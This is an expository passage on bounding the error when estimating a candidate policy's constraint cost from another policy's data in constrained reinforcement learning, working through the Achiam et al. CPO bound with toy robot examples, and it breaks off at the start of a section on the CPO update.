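# Error bounds for estimating constraint costs from another policy's data in constrained reinforcement learning

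## Cost limits and the use of another policy's data

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires one or more kinds of cost, such as time spent in a dangerous area, to stay under a set limit. The agent acts according to a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training changes this rule in many small steps. Before each step, the training algorithm has to predict how much cost the changed policy would incur, using only data from a different policy. Several algorithms rely on inequalities that put an upper limit on the error in this prediction, based on how much the two policies differ.

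### The constrained Markov decision process

Most of this work uses one mathematical model, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent is in a state s_t and picks an action a_t with probability π(a_t|s_t), where π is the policy. It collects a reward r(s_t, a_t) and pays a cost c(s_t, a_t), and the environment moves to a new state with probability P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t). The first state comes from a starting distribution ρ0. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less, and the cost return of the policy is the expected discounted sum:

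J_C(π) = E[ c(s_0, a_0) + γ c(s_1, a_1) + γ² c(s_2, a_2) + … ]

The reward return J(π) has the same form with r in place of c. The task is to find the policy with the largest J(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ b, where b is the cost limit. With several costs there are several limits. (Papers disagree on the letter. Many write d for the limit, which invites confusion, because d also stands for distributions over states.)

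The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for the common choice γ = 0.99. With that choice, if each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a cost return above 100.

The usual examples are tasks for simulated robots. OpenAI published a set of them as *Safety Gym* (2019), which Ji, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt and extended in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). In the task PointGoal1, a small robot earns reward by driving to a goal, which then moves to a new place. Hazards, which are areas that incur a cost when the robot enters them, are scattered over the floor. According to *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022), the hazards often lie on the way to the goal and need not slow the robot down, so the quickest route often incurs a cost. Ji and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode. Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard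 method that optimizes only reward, ended with a cost of 1.93 times that limit, or about 48. Its cost was between 1.3 and 38 times the limit in all 26 single-agent tasks of their comparison.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons against this. The designer cannot know in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety, and a penalty that yields a safe final policy does not guarantee safe policies during training. The second reason matters most for what follows, because it means that every intermediate policy should satisfy the cost limit.

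The limit applies to an average, though. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) objects that such a limit treats rare, severe cost events the same as frequent, mild ones. One stricter requirement is a cap on the cost of every step, which Kushwaha and colleagues illustrate with torque limits on robot arms. A guarantee about J_C does not ensure that any individual run stays within such a cap.

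### Why each update needs a forecast

If the environment's transition probabilities are known and there are few states, linear programming can solve a CMDP exactly without data from any policy. Neither condition holds for a robot whose policy is a neural network, so the usual approach is local search. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) defines the ideal update as the policy with the highest reward return among those that are within some distance of the current policy π and have a cost return of at most b.

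To do this, the algorithm must know J_C(π') for each of the many candidate policies π' it considers. Running each candidate in the environment would take far too many trials, and the algorithm would discover that a candidate drives through hazards only by letting it do so. The algorithm does have a batch of trajectories, which are the sequences of states, actions and costs that π produced. Sometimes the batch is older and comes from a behavior policy μ that is neither the current policy nor the candidate. Predicting a policy's return from another policy's trajectories is called off-policy evaluation.

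In a toy example of this difficulty, a robot is either far from a hazard or right beside it, and at each step it either goes straight or takes a detour. It starts far away. Going straight from there brings it beside the hazard, and going straight again costs 1 and leaves it there. A detour costs nothing and always takes it far away. The current policy π goes straight with probability 0.1 in both states, and the candidate π' does so with probability 0.2.

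If a policy goes straight with probability p, the robot is beside the hazard with probability p at every step after the first, and when it is there, it incurs a cost with probability p. The policy's cost return at γ = 0.99 is therefore 99p², which is 0.99 for π and 3.96 for π'. If the limit b is 3, the current policy π is well within it and the candidate π' exceeds it, but the algorithm must detect this using only trajectories from π.

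### Reweighting whole trajectories

There is a way to do this with no systematic error. The probability that π produces a given trajectory τ is a product of the starting probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities:

p_π(τ) = ρ0(s_0) π(a_0|s_0) P(s_1|s_0, a_0) π(a_1|s_1) P(s_2|s_1, a_1) …

The corresponding product for π' contains the same ρ0 and the same P. Dividing one by the other cancels them, and only the policies' own probabilities remain:

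w(τ) = [π'(a_0|s_0) / π(a_0|s_0)] × [π'(a_1|s_1) / π(a_1|s_1)] × …

So the algorithm can compute w(τ) without a model of the environment. If C(τ) is the discounted cost of trajectory τ, then the average of w(τ)C(τ) over trajectories from π is Σ_τ p_π(τ) w(τ) C(τ) = Σ_τ p_π'(τ) C(τ) = J_C(π'). This method, called importance weighting, is unbiased as long as π gives some probability to every action that π' might take.

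The variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the toy example, the two policies differ by only ten percentage points, but each straight move multiplies the weight by 2 and each detour multiplies it by 8/9. The mean of the squared factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 64/81, or 10/9, and because the steps are independent, the variance of the weight after H steps is (10/9)^H − 1. This is 1.9 for 10 steps and about 37,600 for 100 steps. At 100 steps, an algorithm would need nearly four million trajectories to estimate even the average weight, which is known to be 1, with a standard error of 0.1.

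The average weight is 1 because a few rare runs with many straight moves have enormous weights. A typical run of 100 steps under π has 10 straight moves and 90 detours, and its weight is about 0.026. Nearly all trajectories look like this and count for almost nothing. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that this pattern is general. Under mild conditions, a trajectory's weight tends to zero with probability one as the trajectory grows, even though its expectation stays at 1. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the paper also shows that the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially with trajectory length. Since the estimate is unbiased, its mean squared error equals this variance, as *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) also points out.

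*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name "curse of horizon" and illustrates it with an extreme example. An agent walks on a ring of states. The behavior policy steps clockwise with probability ρ and the target policy does so with probability 1−ρ, so in the long run both visit every state equally often. The variance of the trajectory weight over n steps is exactly A^n − 1, with A = (ρ³ + (1−ρ)³) / (ρ(1−ρ)). At ρ = 0.6 and 100 steps, the variance is about five million, even though there is no difference in long-run state visits to correct. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common remedy, often lowers the variance but does not remove the exponential growth.

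A variant of this method weights the cost at step t only by the single-step ratios up to step t, since later actions cannot affect earlier costs. It is also unbiased and usually has lower variance, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill construct a two-step problem in which its variance is 0.245, compared with 0.12 for the method that uses all the ratios. They also show that its variance grows only with the square of the episode length if the discount factor γ times the largest single-step ratio is at most 1. In the toy example that ratio is 2, so γ would have to be 0.5 or less.

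### Reweighting single actions

A cheaper method drops the product and keeps one factor. It starts from the discounted state distribution of a policy,

d^π(s) = (1−γ) [ P(s_0 = s) + γ P(s_1 = s) + γ² P(s_2 = s) + … ],

where the probabilities are those under π. This is how often π visits each state, with later visits weighted down, and the factor 1−γ makes the values add up to 1. The cost return is then 1/(1−γ) times the average of c(s, a) for states drawn from d^π and actions drawn from π. Multiplying each sampled cost by the single ratio π'(a|s)/π(a|s) corrects the actions. In the toy example this weight has a variance of 0.11, however long the run.

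However, the states in the data are still those that π visits. The toy robot is beside the hazard at about one step in ten under π, but would be there at about one in five under π'. Reweighting the immediate costs gives 1.98 instead of the true value of 3.96, because it accounts for the additional straight moves beside the hazard but not for the additional arrivals there.

Part of the gap can be closed by replacing immediate cost with future cost. The cost value V_C(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s onward when π acts. The action value Q_C(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and π acts afterwards. Their difference, A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s), is the cost advantage: how much more future cost an action brings in a state than the policy's average there. A straight move from far away costs nothing at once, but its advantage is positive, since it puts the robot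 where costs occur. With advantages the estimate becomes

surrogate cost = J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) × the average of A_C(s, a), with s drawn from d^π and a from π'.

In the toy example, the candidate's average advantage is 0.0099 far from the hazard and 0.1099 beside it. Under π, the robot's discounted share of time is 0.901 far from the hazard and 0.099 beside it. Weighting the advantages by these shares gives an average of 0.0198. Multiplying this by 100 and adding 0.99 gives 2.97.

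That estimate is much closer to 3.96, but at b = 3 a candidate can still satisfy the limit under the surrogate cost while breaking it in truth. If the probability of going straight rises from p to p + Δ, the true cost return is 99p² + 198pΔ + 99Δ². The surrogate cost includes only the first two terms. The third term, 0.99 here, arises because the robot both arrives beside the hazard more often and drives on more often once there. This term is proportional to the square of the change, so the surrogate cost is very accurate for tiny updates and poor for large ones. Achiam and colleagues rely on the general result that the surrogate agrees with the true return to first order around the current policy.

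Replacing d^π with d^π' would make the formula exact, but no one has samples from d^π' before running π'. One could estimate the ratio of the two distributions, as Liu, Tang and colleagues do, along with much work on fixed datasets. The alternative is to leave the states uncorrected and bound the resulting error, which requires a measure of how different the two policies are.

### Measuring the distance between policies

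The total variation (TV) distance between two policies in a state s is half the summed absolute difference of their action probabilities:

TV(s) = ½ Σ_a |π'(a|s) − π(a|s)|

The total variation distance between two policies ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they never choose the same action. If one policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and the other with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the distance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

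Algorithms more often control the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π'||π) = Σ_a π'(a|s) ln[ π'(a|s) / π(a|s) ],

which for the same numbers is 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(8/9), or about 0.044. The order matters. With the policies swapped the result is about 0.037. The divergence is zero only for identical policies, and it is infinite if π' uses an action that π never takes.

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), relates the two measures. Here the right-hand side is √0.0222, or about 0.149, while the true TV distance is 0.1. A bound that uses KL to bound TV is therefore about 50% larger than necessary in this case, before counting any other source of looseness.

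Total variation (TV) distance and KL divergence compare two policies at a single state, but an algorithm has to handle all states at once. Achiam and colleagues average over d^π, the state distribution that the data already represent. At each state, the TV distance is at most √(KL/2). Because the square root is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the average TV distance is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence. Keeping the average KL divergence to at most 0.01 therefore keeps the average TV distance to at most 0.071. Halving this bound requires a KL limit one quarter as large.

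### Three errors, and the side that matters

The figure of 2.97 for the toy robot is based on perfect knowledge of everything except the candidate's state visits. A real algorithm has two other sources of error, and the three errors behave differently.

The change in visited states causes the first error, the missing 0.99. This error remains even with infinitely many trajectories from π and exact advantages. Only a smaller policy change or a correction of the state distribution reduces it. The distance-based inequalities apply to this error.

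The second error comes from sampling. J_C(π) and the average advantage are estimated by averaging over a finite batch, and their random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so four times as much data roughly halves it.

The third source of error is the advantages themselves, which usually come from a cost critic, a neural network trained to predict future cost. If the network cannot represent the true values, or has not finished learning them, more trajectories may not reduce the error. The factor 1/(1−γ) also magnifies small biases. When γ = 0.99, a bias of 0.01 in the average advantage becomes an error of 1 in the cost return, as large as the state-visit error in the toy example.

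Achiam and colleagues list "approximation and sampling errors" separately from the constraint violations that their theorem allows. The approximation errors also include those of the optimizer, which solves a simplified version of the update. A theorem about changed state visits alone does not cover any of these errors.

A bound on the state-visit error has two sides: the true return lies between the surrogate minus an error term and the surrogate plus that term. For reward the useful side is the lower one. If even the pessimistic figure exceeds the current return, the update is an improvement. For cost the pessimistic figure is the upper one, and a candidate is certain to respect the limit when

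surrogate cost + error term ≤ b.

A lower bound on a candidate policy's cost can prove that the policy is unsafe but not that it is safe. An upper bound that is too high causes the algorithm to reject good candidates and learn more slowly, while an estimate that is too low causes it to accept a policy that violates the cost limit.

The usefulness of the upper bound depends on the slack, which is the distance from the surrogate cost to the limit, and on the largest possible cost return. The toy candidate has a slack of 0.03, and any valid error term is at least 0.99, so the bound correctly rules the candidate out. The largest possible cost return is 100 when each step costs at most 1 and γ = 0.99. An upper bound above this maximum is vacuous because it is weaker than what was known before anyone collected data.

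## How the cost gap between two policies is bounded

The upper bound that many later methods build on comes from Achiam and colleagues. For any current policy π and any candidate π',

J_C(π') ≤ J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) × E[A_C(s, a)] + 2γ ε_C/(1−γ)² × E[TV(s)].

Both averages run over states drawn from d^π, the state distribution of the data, and the actions in the first average come from π'. The first two terms are the surrogate cost. The third is the error term, which covers the change in visited states. Its factor ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the candidate's expected cost advantage:

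ε_C = max_s | Σ_a π'(a|s) A_C(s, a) |

The proof starts from an exact formula for the cost gap and then replaces two quantities in it with larger ones. A two-state example shows how much each replacement adds.

A robot is either in a normal state or in a hazard state. In the normal state it can choose "fast", which takes it to the hazard state, or "slow", which leaves it where it is. Any step taken in the hazard state costs 1 and leads back to the normal state. The robot starts in the normal state, and γ is 0.9. If a policy chooses "fast" with probability p, the cost values satisfy

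V_C(hazard) = 1 + γ V_C(normal)
V_C(normal) = γ [ p V_C(hazard) + (1−p) V_C(normal) ],

and solving these two equations gives J_C = V_C(normal) = γp / ((1−γ)(1+γp)). The current policy has p = 0.1 and a cost return of 0.826. The candidate has p = 0.2 and a cost return of 1.525, so the true gap is 0.700.

### An exact formula for the gap

Let f be any bounded function that assigns a number to each state, and define

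δ_f(s, a, s') = c(s, a) + γ f(s') − f(s).

Now add up γ^t δ_f(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) along a trajectory. Each state after the first contributes its f-value twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. What remains is the discounted cost of the trajectory minus f(s_0). Averaging over the trajectories of π' therefore gives

J_C(π') = E[f(s_0)] + 1/(1−γ) × E[δ_f(s, a, s')],

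with s drawn from d^π', a from π' and s' from the environment.

If f is the cost value V_C of the current policy, the average of f(s_0) is J_C(π), and the average of δ_f over next states is the cost advantage A_C(s, a). The formula becomes

J_C(π') − J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) × E[A_C(s, a)], with s from d^π' and a from π'.

The candidate policy's extra cost over π is the discounted sum of the advantages, measured against π, of the actions the candidate takes along its own path. Later papers credit this result, the performance-difference identity, to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002).

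In the example, "fast" has a cost advantage of 0.743 in the normal state and "slow" has a cost advantage of −0.083. The candidate's expected advantage in that state is 0.2 × 0.743 − 0.8 × 0.083, or 0.0826. In the hazard state the robot has no choice, so the expected advantage is zero. The candidate's discounted share of time in the normal state is 1/(1+0.18) = 0.847. Multiplying 0.847 by 0.0826 and by 10 gives the true cost gap of 0.700.

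### Replacing the unknown state distribution

The identity needs the share of 0.847, which belongs to the candidate and is unknown before anyone runs it. Write Ā(s) for the candidate's expected cost advantage in state s. The average in the identity then splits into two sums:

Σ_s d^π'(s) Ā(s) = Σ_s d^π(s) Ā(s) + Σ_s [d^π'(s) − d^π(s)] Ā(s)

The first sum on the right is the one in the surrogate cost. The second, divided by 1−γ, is exactly the term the surrogate omits. Every step of the proof so far is an equality.

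The current policy spends 1/1.09 = 0.917 of its discounted time in the normal state. The surrogate cost is therefore 0.826 + 10 × 0.917 × 0.0826 = 1.583, which is 0.058 above the true 1.525. The surrogate is too high here because the candidate spends less time in the only state where its choices matter. The algorithm needs an error term because it has no access to this fact. In the toy example of the previous section the surrogate was too low, so the proof has to cover errors of both signs.

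Hölder's inequality bounds the missing sum. In the form that Achiam and colleagues use, the absolute value of a sum of products Σ x(s) y(s) is at most Σ |x(s)| times the largest |y(s)|. With x as the difference between the state distributions and y as Ā, this gives

| error of the surrogate | ≤ 1/(1−γ) × ‖d^π' − d^π‖₁ × ε_C,

where ‖·‖₁, the L1 norm, adds up absolute values. The L1 gap between two distributions is twice their total variation distance and is at most 2.

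In the example, the share of the robot's time spent in the normal state falls by 0.070 and the share spent in the hazard state rises by 0.070, so the L1 gap is 0.140. Multiplying this by ε_C = 0.0826 and by 10 gives a bound of 0.116, exactly twice the true error. The bound is too large because Hölder's inequality multiplies both changes by ε_C, although Ā is zero in the hazard state.

Subtracting a constant from Ā can tighten the bound. The differences d^π'(s) − d^π(s) add up to zero, so the subtraction leaves the sum unchanged. The best constant is the midpoint between the largest and smallest values of Ā, which makes the largest absolute value half the span of Ā, (max Ā − min Ā)/2. This never exceeds ε_C. In the example, half the span is 0.0413, and the resulting bound equals the true error of 0.058.

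Achiam and colleagues remark that other choices at this step "may lead to novel and useful bounds". For instance, Hölder's inequality also allows Euclidean norms on both factors. In the example, this gives a bound of 0.082, which is between the true error and the paper's bound of 0.116. But the next step of the proof bounds only the L1 gap.

### How far the state distributions can move apart

The L1 gap still contains d^π'. A lemma replaces it by the average distance between the two policies:

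‖d^π' − d^π‖₁ ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) × E[TV(s)], with s from d^π

Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, proved this lemma a year before the paper on constrained problems and believed it to be new. The proof is short. Let P_π be the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities when π acts, and treat a state distribution as a vector. The discounted distribution satisfies

d^π = (1−γ) ρ0 + γ P_π d^π,

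because each discounted visit is either a start or follows from an earlier visit. Write the same equation for π' and subtract. After regrouping,

d^π' − d^π = γ P_π' (d^π' − d^π) + γ (P_π' − P_π) d^π,

and solving for the difference gives

d^π' − d^π = γ (I − γ P_π')⁻¹ (P_π' − P_π) d^π.

The vector (P_π' − P_π) d^π is the change in the distribution of the robot's next state when it starts in a state drawn from the data and takes one step under the new policy π' instead of π. The inverse matrix equals I + γP_π' + γ²P_π'² + …, so multiplying by it adds this change to its discounted effects at all later steps under π'.

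A difference in action probabilities cannot produce a larger difference in next-state probabilities, so the L1 norm of the displaced probability is at most Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a |π'(a|s) − π(a|s)|, which is twice the average TV distance. Multiplying by a transition matrix never increases an L1 norm, so the series increases it by a factor of at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Combining these two bounds proves the lemma. The lemma contains an average over visited states because P_π' − P_π multiplies the state distribution of the data.

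Combining the lemma with Hölder's inequality gives an error term of 2γ ε_C/(1−γ)² × E[TV(s)]. One factor of 1/(1−γ) converts per-step averages into discounted totals, and the other comes from summing the geometric series in γ.

The two policies in the example differ by a TV distance of 0.1 in the normal state and 0 in the hazard state, which gives a weighted average of 0.0917. The lemma bounds the L1 gap by 18 × 0.0917 = 1.65, which is 11.8 times the true gap of 0.140.

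All of that slack comes from the series. Suppose the candidate moves a little probability from the normal state to the hazard state. One step later that probability is back in the normal state, and the remaining displacement changes sign and shrinks to a fifth at every step, so the series is 1 − 0.18 + 0.0324 − … = 0.847. The proof instead uses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, as if a displaced robot never returned to the path it would otherwise have followed.

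In some environments, the effect of an action never fades. Suppose a robot chooses between two rooms at the start and then stays in its room forever. If the candidate policy chooses the first room with probability Δ higher than the data-collecting policy does, the L1 gap between their discounted state distributions is 2γΔ. The start state has a discounted share of only 1−γ, so the average TV distance between the policies is (1−γ)Δ, and the lemma's bound is also 2γΔ. So no smaller constant in the lemma is valid for every environment. A tighter bound needs information about how quickly the effect of an action fades.

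With all the pieces in place, the error term for the example is

2 × 0.9 × 0.0826 / 0.01 × 0.0917 = 1.36.

This is 23.6 times the true error of 0.058, with a factor of 11.8 coming from the lemma and a factor of 2 from Hölder's inequality. The guaranteed upper bound on the candidate's cost is 1.58 + 1.36 = 2.95. This bound is still informative, because a cost of 1 per step would give 10 at this discount factor, and even a robot that always chooses "fast" has a cost return of 4.74. But if the cost limit were 2, a check using this bound would reject the candidate, although its true cost of 1.525 is well within the limit.

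### The version with KL divergence

Algorithms that control the KL divergence need one more replacement. Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities replace the average TV distance, and the error term becomes

2γ ε_C/(1−γ)² × √( ½ E[KL(π'||π)] ), with s from d^π.

In the example, the average KL divergence is 0.0407, and the square root of half of it is 0.143, compared with an average TV distance of 0.0917. Using 0.143 in place of the TV distance raises the error term from 1.36 to 2.12 and the upper bound on the cost to 3.70. Nearly all of the increase comes from Pinsker's inequality, which contributes a factor of 1.49. Jensen's inequality contributes a factor of only 1.04, because the robot spends most of its time in one state and there is little to average.

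The TV distance is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality also holds with the policies swapped. Here, KL(π||π') gives an error term of 1.93. There is no theoretical reason to prefer the order that Achiam and colleagues use, and an algorithm that computes both divergences may use the smaller error term.

If the candidate uses an action that π never takes, the KL divergence is infinite and the KL bound is useless. The TV bound stays finite and still holds, but the data contain no samples of that action, so an algorithm that reweights sampled actions cannot estimate the surrogate cost.

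### Why the error shrinks with the square of the step

The error term appears to be proportional to the distance between the policies. The surrogate's true error is quadratic, and a derivation by Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, makes the reason visible. A policy's own average advantage is zero in every state, so one can subtract Σ_a π(a|s) A_C(s, a) from Ā(s) without changing anything. The error of the surrogate is then

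1/(1−γ) × Σ_s [d^π'(s) − d^π(s)] × Σ_a [π'(a|s) − π(a|s)] A_C(s, a).

The error in estimating a candidate policy's cost from the current policy's data is bounded by a product of two terms. The first measures how much the states the agent visits differ between the two policies, and the second measures how much its actions in those states differ. Both terms shrink as the candidate gets closer to the current policy.

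The same holds for the bound, because ε_C also depends on the candidate. It is the largest absolute value of the second difference and is at most 2 × max_s TV(s) × max |A_C(s, a)|. Moving the candidate half the way back, from p = 0.2 to p = 0.15, confirms this:

| Quantity | p = 0.2 | p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| True increase in cost return | 0.700 | 0.364 |
| Error of the surrogate | 0.0578 | 0.0150 |
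| TV error term | 1.364 | 0.341 |
| KL error term | 2.121 | 0.557 |
| TV error term with ε_C fixed at 0.0826 | 1.364 | 0.682 |

The true error falls by a factor of 3.8, and the total variation (TV) error term falls by a factor of exactly 4. The bound is still about 23 times the true error, but it shrinks at nearly the same rate. If ε_C is held fixed, the error term only halves.

Fixing ε_C makes the optimization easier because the coefficient no longer depends on the candidate policy. The algorithm in Achiam's 2016 paper does this for rewards. At each update, it maximizes the average advantage minus a penalty of 2γε/(1−γ) times the average TV distance, with ε set to the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. In the hazard example, the largest absolute cost advantage is 0.743. Using this value for ε_C raises the error term to 12.3, which makes the bound vacuous because no policy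 in this example has a cost return above 4.74.

For rewards, a policy change with average TV distance x can raise the average advantage by at most 2εx, while the penalty for the change is 2γεx/(1−γ), or 18εx at γ = 0.9. Whenever γ is above one half, the penalty exceeds any possible gain, so the best choice is to leave the policy as it is. The guarantee that returns never fall then holds only because the policy does not change. Achiam warns that a worst-case value of ε may make the steps too conservative and that a heuristic value may let performance fall.

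If the current policy's cost is strictly below the limit, a small enough step always keeps the new policy's cost within the limit, even when the error term is proportional to the distance between the two policies. However, such an error term makes the steps much shorter than they need to be.

### Any function in place of the value function

The value function V_C entered the proof only as a choice of f. Theorem 1 of Achiam and colleagues keeps f arbitrary. Define

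L_f = E[ (π'(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1) δ_f(s, a, s') ], where s is drawn from d^π, a from π and s' from the environment, and ε_f = max_s | E[δ_f(s, a, s')] |, where a is drawn from π' and s' from the environment.

Then for every f the difference J_C(π') − J_C(π) lies between

L_f/(1−γ) − 2γ ε_f/(1−γ)² × E[TV(s)] and L_f/(1−γ) + 2γ ε_f/(1−γ)² × E[TV(s)].

The paper states the theorem for rewards and applies it to costs in a corollary. Setting f = V_C in the upper bound gives Corollary 2, the cost bound from the start of this section. The lower bound gives Corollary 1, the reward bound, when rewards and their value function replace costs and V_C. Corollary 3 replaces TV distance with KL divergence.

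The quality of the bound depends heavily on f. The crudest choice is f = 0, which makes δ_f the immediate cost. In the example, only the hazard state has a cost and the policies do not differ there, so L_f and the estimated change are both zero. ε_f is 1 and the error term is 16.5, which makes the bound vacuous. With f = V_C, the error term is 1.36.

The best choice of f is the cost value function of the candidate policy π'. The average of δ_f over next states is then the advantage of an action measured against π'. This advantage averages to zero over the actions of π' in every state, so ε_f is zero, the error term disappears however far apart the policies are, and L_f/(1−γ) equals the true gap. In the example, this choice gives δ_f an average of 0.610 for "fast" and −0.153 for "slow" in the normal state. The candidate moves 0.1 of probability from "slow" to "fast", so L_f is 0.917 × 0.1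 × (0.610 + 0.153) = 0.0700, and multiplying by 10 gives the gap of 0.700.

Achiam and colleagues point out that setting f to the candidate policy's value function is impractical, since finding that function for every candidate takes too much computation. An algorithm that had it could also compute J_C(π') directly. The coefficient ε_f measures the mismatch between f and the candidate's value function, so the error term with f = V_C is small when the candidate's future costs resemble those of the current policy.

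The theorem does not require f to be accurate, so an algorithm can use the output of a learned cost critic as f, provided the averages and ε_f are computed for that same f. A poor critic widens the interval but does not invalidate it. However, ε_f is a maximum over all states, including those that never occur in the data, so no finite batch can measure it in a large environment.

The documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for constrained reinforcement learning, prints Corollary 2 with the inequality reversed and a minus sign before the error term. This gives a valid lower bound on the cost, but checking a cost limit requires an upper bound. In the hazard example the lower bound is 0.22, so anyone who mistook it for an upper bound would accept the candidate policy under a limit of 1, although its real cost is 1.525.

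### Earlier bounds and the maximum over states

The first guarantee of this type applied only to mixture updates. In Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration, the new policy follows the old policy with probability 1−α and some target policy with probability α in every state. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) gives a slightly simplified form of the guarantee, which bounds the surrogate's error by 2γεα²/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest absolute expected advantage of the target policy in any state.

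An intuitive argument leads to the same expression. At each step, the mixture follows the target policy with probability α. By step t it has done so at least once with probability at most αt, and until then the robot has behaved exactly as under the old policy. The state at step t therefore contributes to the error with probability at most αt. Its contribution is at most 2αε, because the mixture's expected advantage is α times that of the target policy. Summing 2α²εtγ^t over all steps gives 2γεα²/(1−γ)². The denominator is squared because of the factor t, which reflects the mixture's greater number of chances to deviate by later steps.

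Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, since a mixture of two networks is in general not a network of the same size. Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to arbitrary pairs of policies. They used the fact that two policies with TV distance α in a state can share their randomness in such a way that they choose the same action with probability 1−α. Their error term is

4γε/(1−γ)² × (max_s TV(s))²,

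where ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any single action. Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, had already proposed to choose at each iteration the policy that maximizes a lower bound on the improvement. A longer journal version, also titled *Safe Policy Iteration*, explains why such small updates help: one policy's action values predict another policy's performance well when both visit similar states, and similar policies do.

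According to Achiam, the bounds of Pirotta and colleagues and of Schulman and colleagues both penalize the maximum policy distance over all states. He objects that this maximum can't be evaluated when the set of states is unknown, and that a single rare state can dominate it when the set is large. Suppose a candidate policy differs from π only in one state, where π spends 0.1% of its discounted time, and never takes the actions π would take there. The maximum TV distance is 1, but the average weighted by π's discounted time in each state is 0.001.

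Replacing the average TV distance by the maximum, and ε_C by its limit of 2 × max TV × max |A_C|, turns the newer bound into that of Schulman and colleagues, with the same constant 4. The newer TV bound is therefore never the weaker of the two. These bounds apply to costs as well as rewards, because one can treat a cost as a negative reward. For the hazard example they give the following error terms, where the true error is 0.058:

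| Bound | Measure of policy change | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford, mixtures only | mixing weight α = 1/9 | 1.65 |
| Schulman and colleagues, TV | maximum, 0.100 | 2.68 |
| Schulman and colleagues, KL | maximum, 0.0367 | 9.82 |
| Achiam and colleagues, TV | average, 0.0917 | 1.36 |
| Achiam and colleagues, KL | average, 0.0407 | 2.12 |

The first row treats the candidate as a mixture of the current policy and one that always chooses "fast". The KL bound of Schulman and colleagues is so large partly because it uses TV² ≤ KL, which is weaker than Pinsker's inequality by a factor of 2. Averaging over states tightens the bound only slightly in this example, because the robot spends 92% of its time in the one state where the policies differ. Most of the improvement over their TV bound comes from the more precise ε_C, which is 0.0826 instead of the 0.149 that the earlier argument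 would use.

Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty from their theory would make the steps very small, and that limiting the KL divergence in every state was impractical because it required too many constraints. Their algorithm instead limits the average KL divergence, which they called a heuristic approximation. In their experiments, it performed about as well as limiting the maximum. The average-distance bound later provided a guarantee for this choice, and Constrained Policy Optimization derives both its update and its worst-case constraint violation from that bound. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that Peter Chen independently derived an equivalent bound at about the same time.

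However, ε_C is still a maximum over states. If the candidate has a very large expected cost advantage in some state that π almost never visits, ε_C is large even though that state barely affects the average TV distance. This caution is justified because the candidate might visit that state often, but it also means that an algorithm still cannot estimate the complete error term from its batch.

The inequality holds for any pair of policies, including neural networks, but it requires exact averages and a valid ε_C. Guarantees that hold under approximation are harder to obtain. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that conservative and safe policy iteration still lack versions that use function approximation and guarantee improvement at each step.

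### What "tight" means in the theorem

Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight because the gap and both of its bounds are zero when π' = π. If the current policy is within the cost limit, an algorithm that enforces the upper bound therefore always has at least one admissible choice, which is to keep that policy. Tightness in this sense doesn't show how accurate the bounds are for any other policy, since they would still be tight if the error term were a thousand times larger.

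The toy robot from the previous section shows how loose the bound can be when γ is close to 1. In that example, γ was 0.99, the policies differed by a TV distance of 0.1 in both states, and the surrogate cost of 2.97 was 0.99 below the true value. The largest expected advantage was 0.1099, so the error term is 2 × 0.99 × 0.1099 / 0.0001 × 0.1, or about 218, even though no policy there can have a cost return above 100. The error term is 220 times the true error, and the lemma alone accounts for a factor of 100. The lemma limits the L1 gap between the state distributions to 19.8, although no two distributions can be more than 2 apart.

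Simply capping the L1 gap at 2 lowers the error term to 22, and using half the span of the expected advantage lowers it further to 10. When the cap applies, however, the bound no longer depends on how far the visited states have shifted. The lemma improves on the cap only if the average TV distance is below (1−γ)/γ, which is 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0101 for γ = 0.99. An algorithm that relies on KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality would have to keep the average KL divergence below about 0.0002 to meet the second threshold.

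## Constrained Policy Optimization: the bound turned into an algorithm

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) chooses each new policy by solving an optimization problem derived from the cost bound. Achiam and colleagues give two versions of this problem. The first keeps the bound's whole error term, and its solution provably satisfies the cost limit. The second drops the error term and only restricts how far the policy may move, which allows larger steps but also lets the cost exceed the limit. They use the name CPO for the second version and run all their experiments with it.

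### The update that respects the limit

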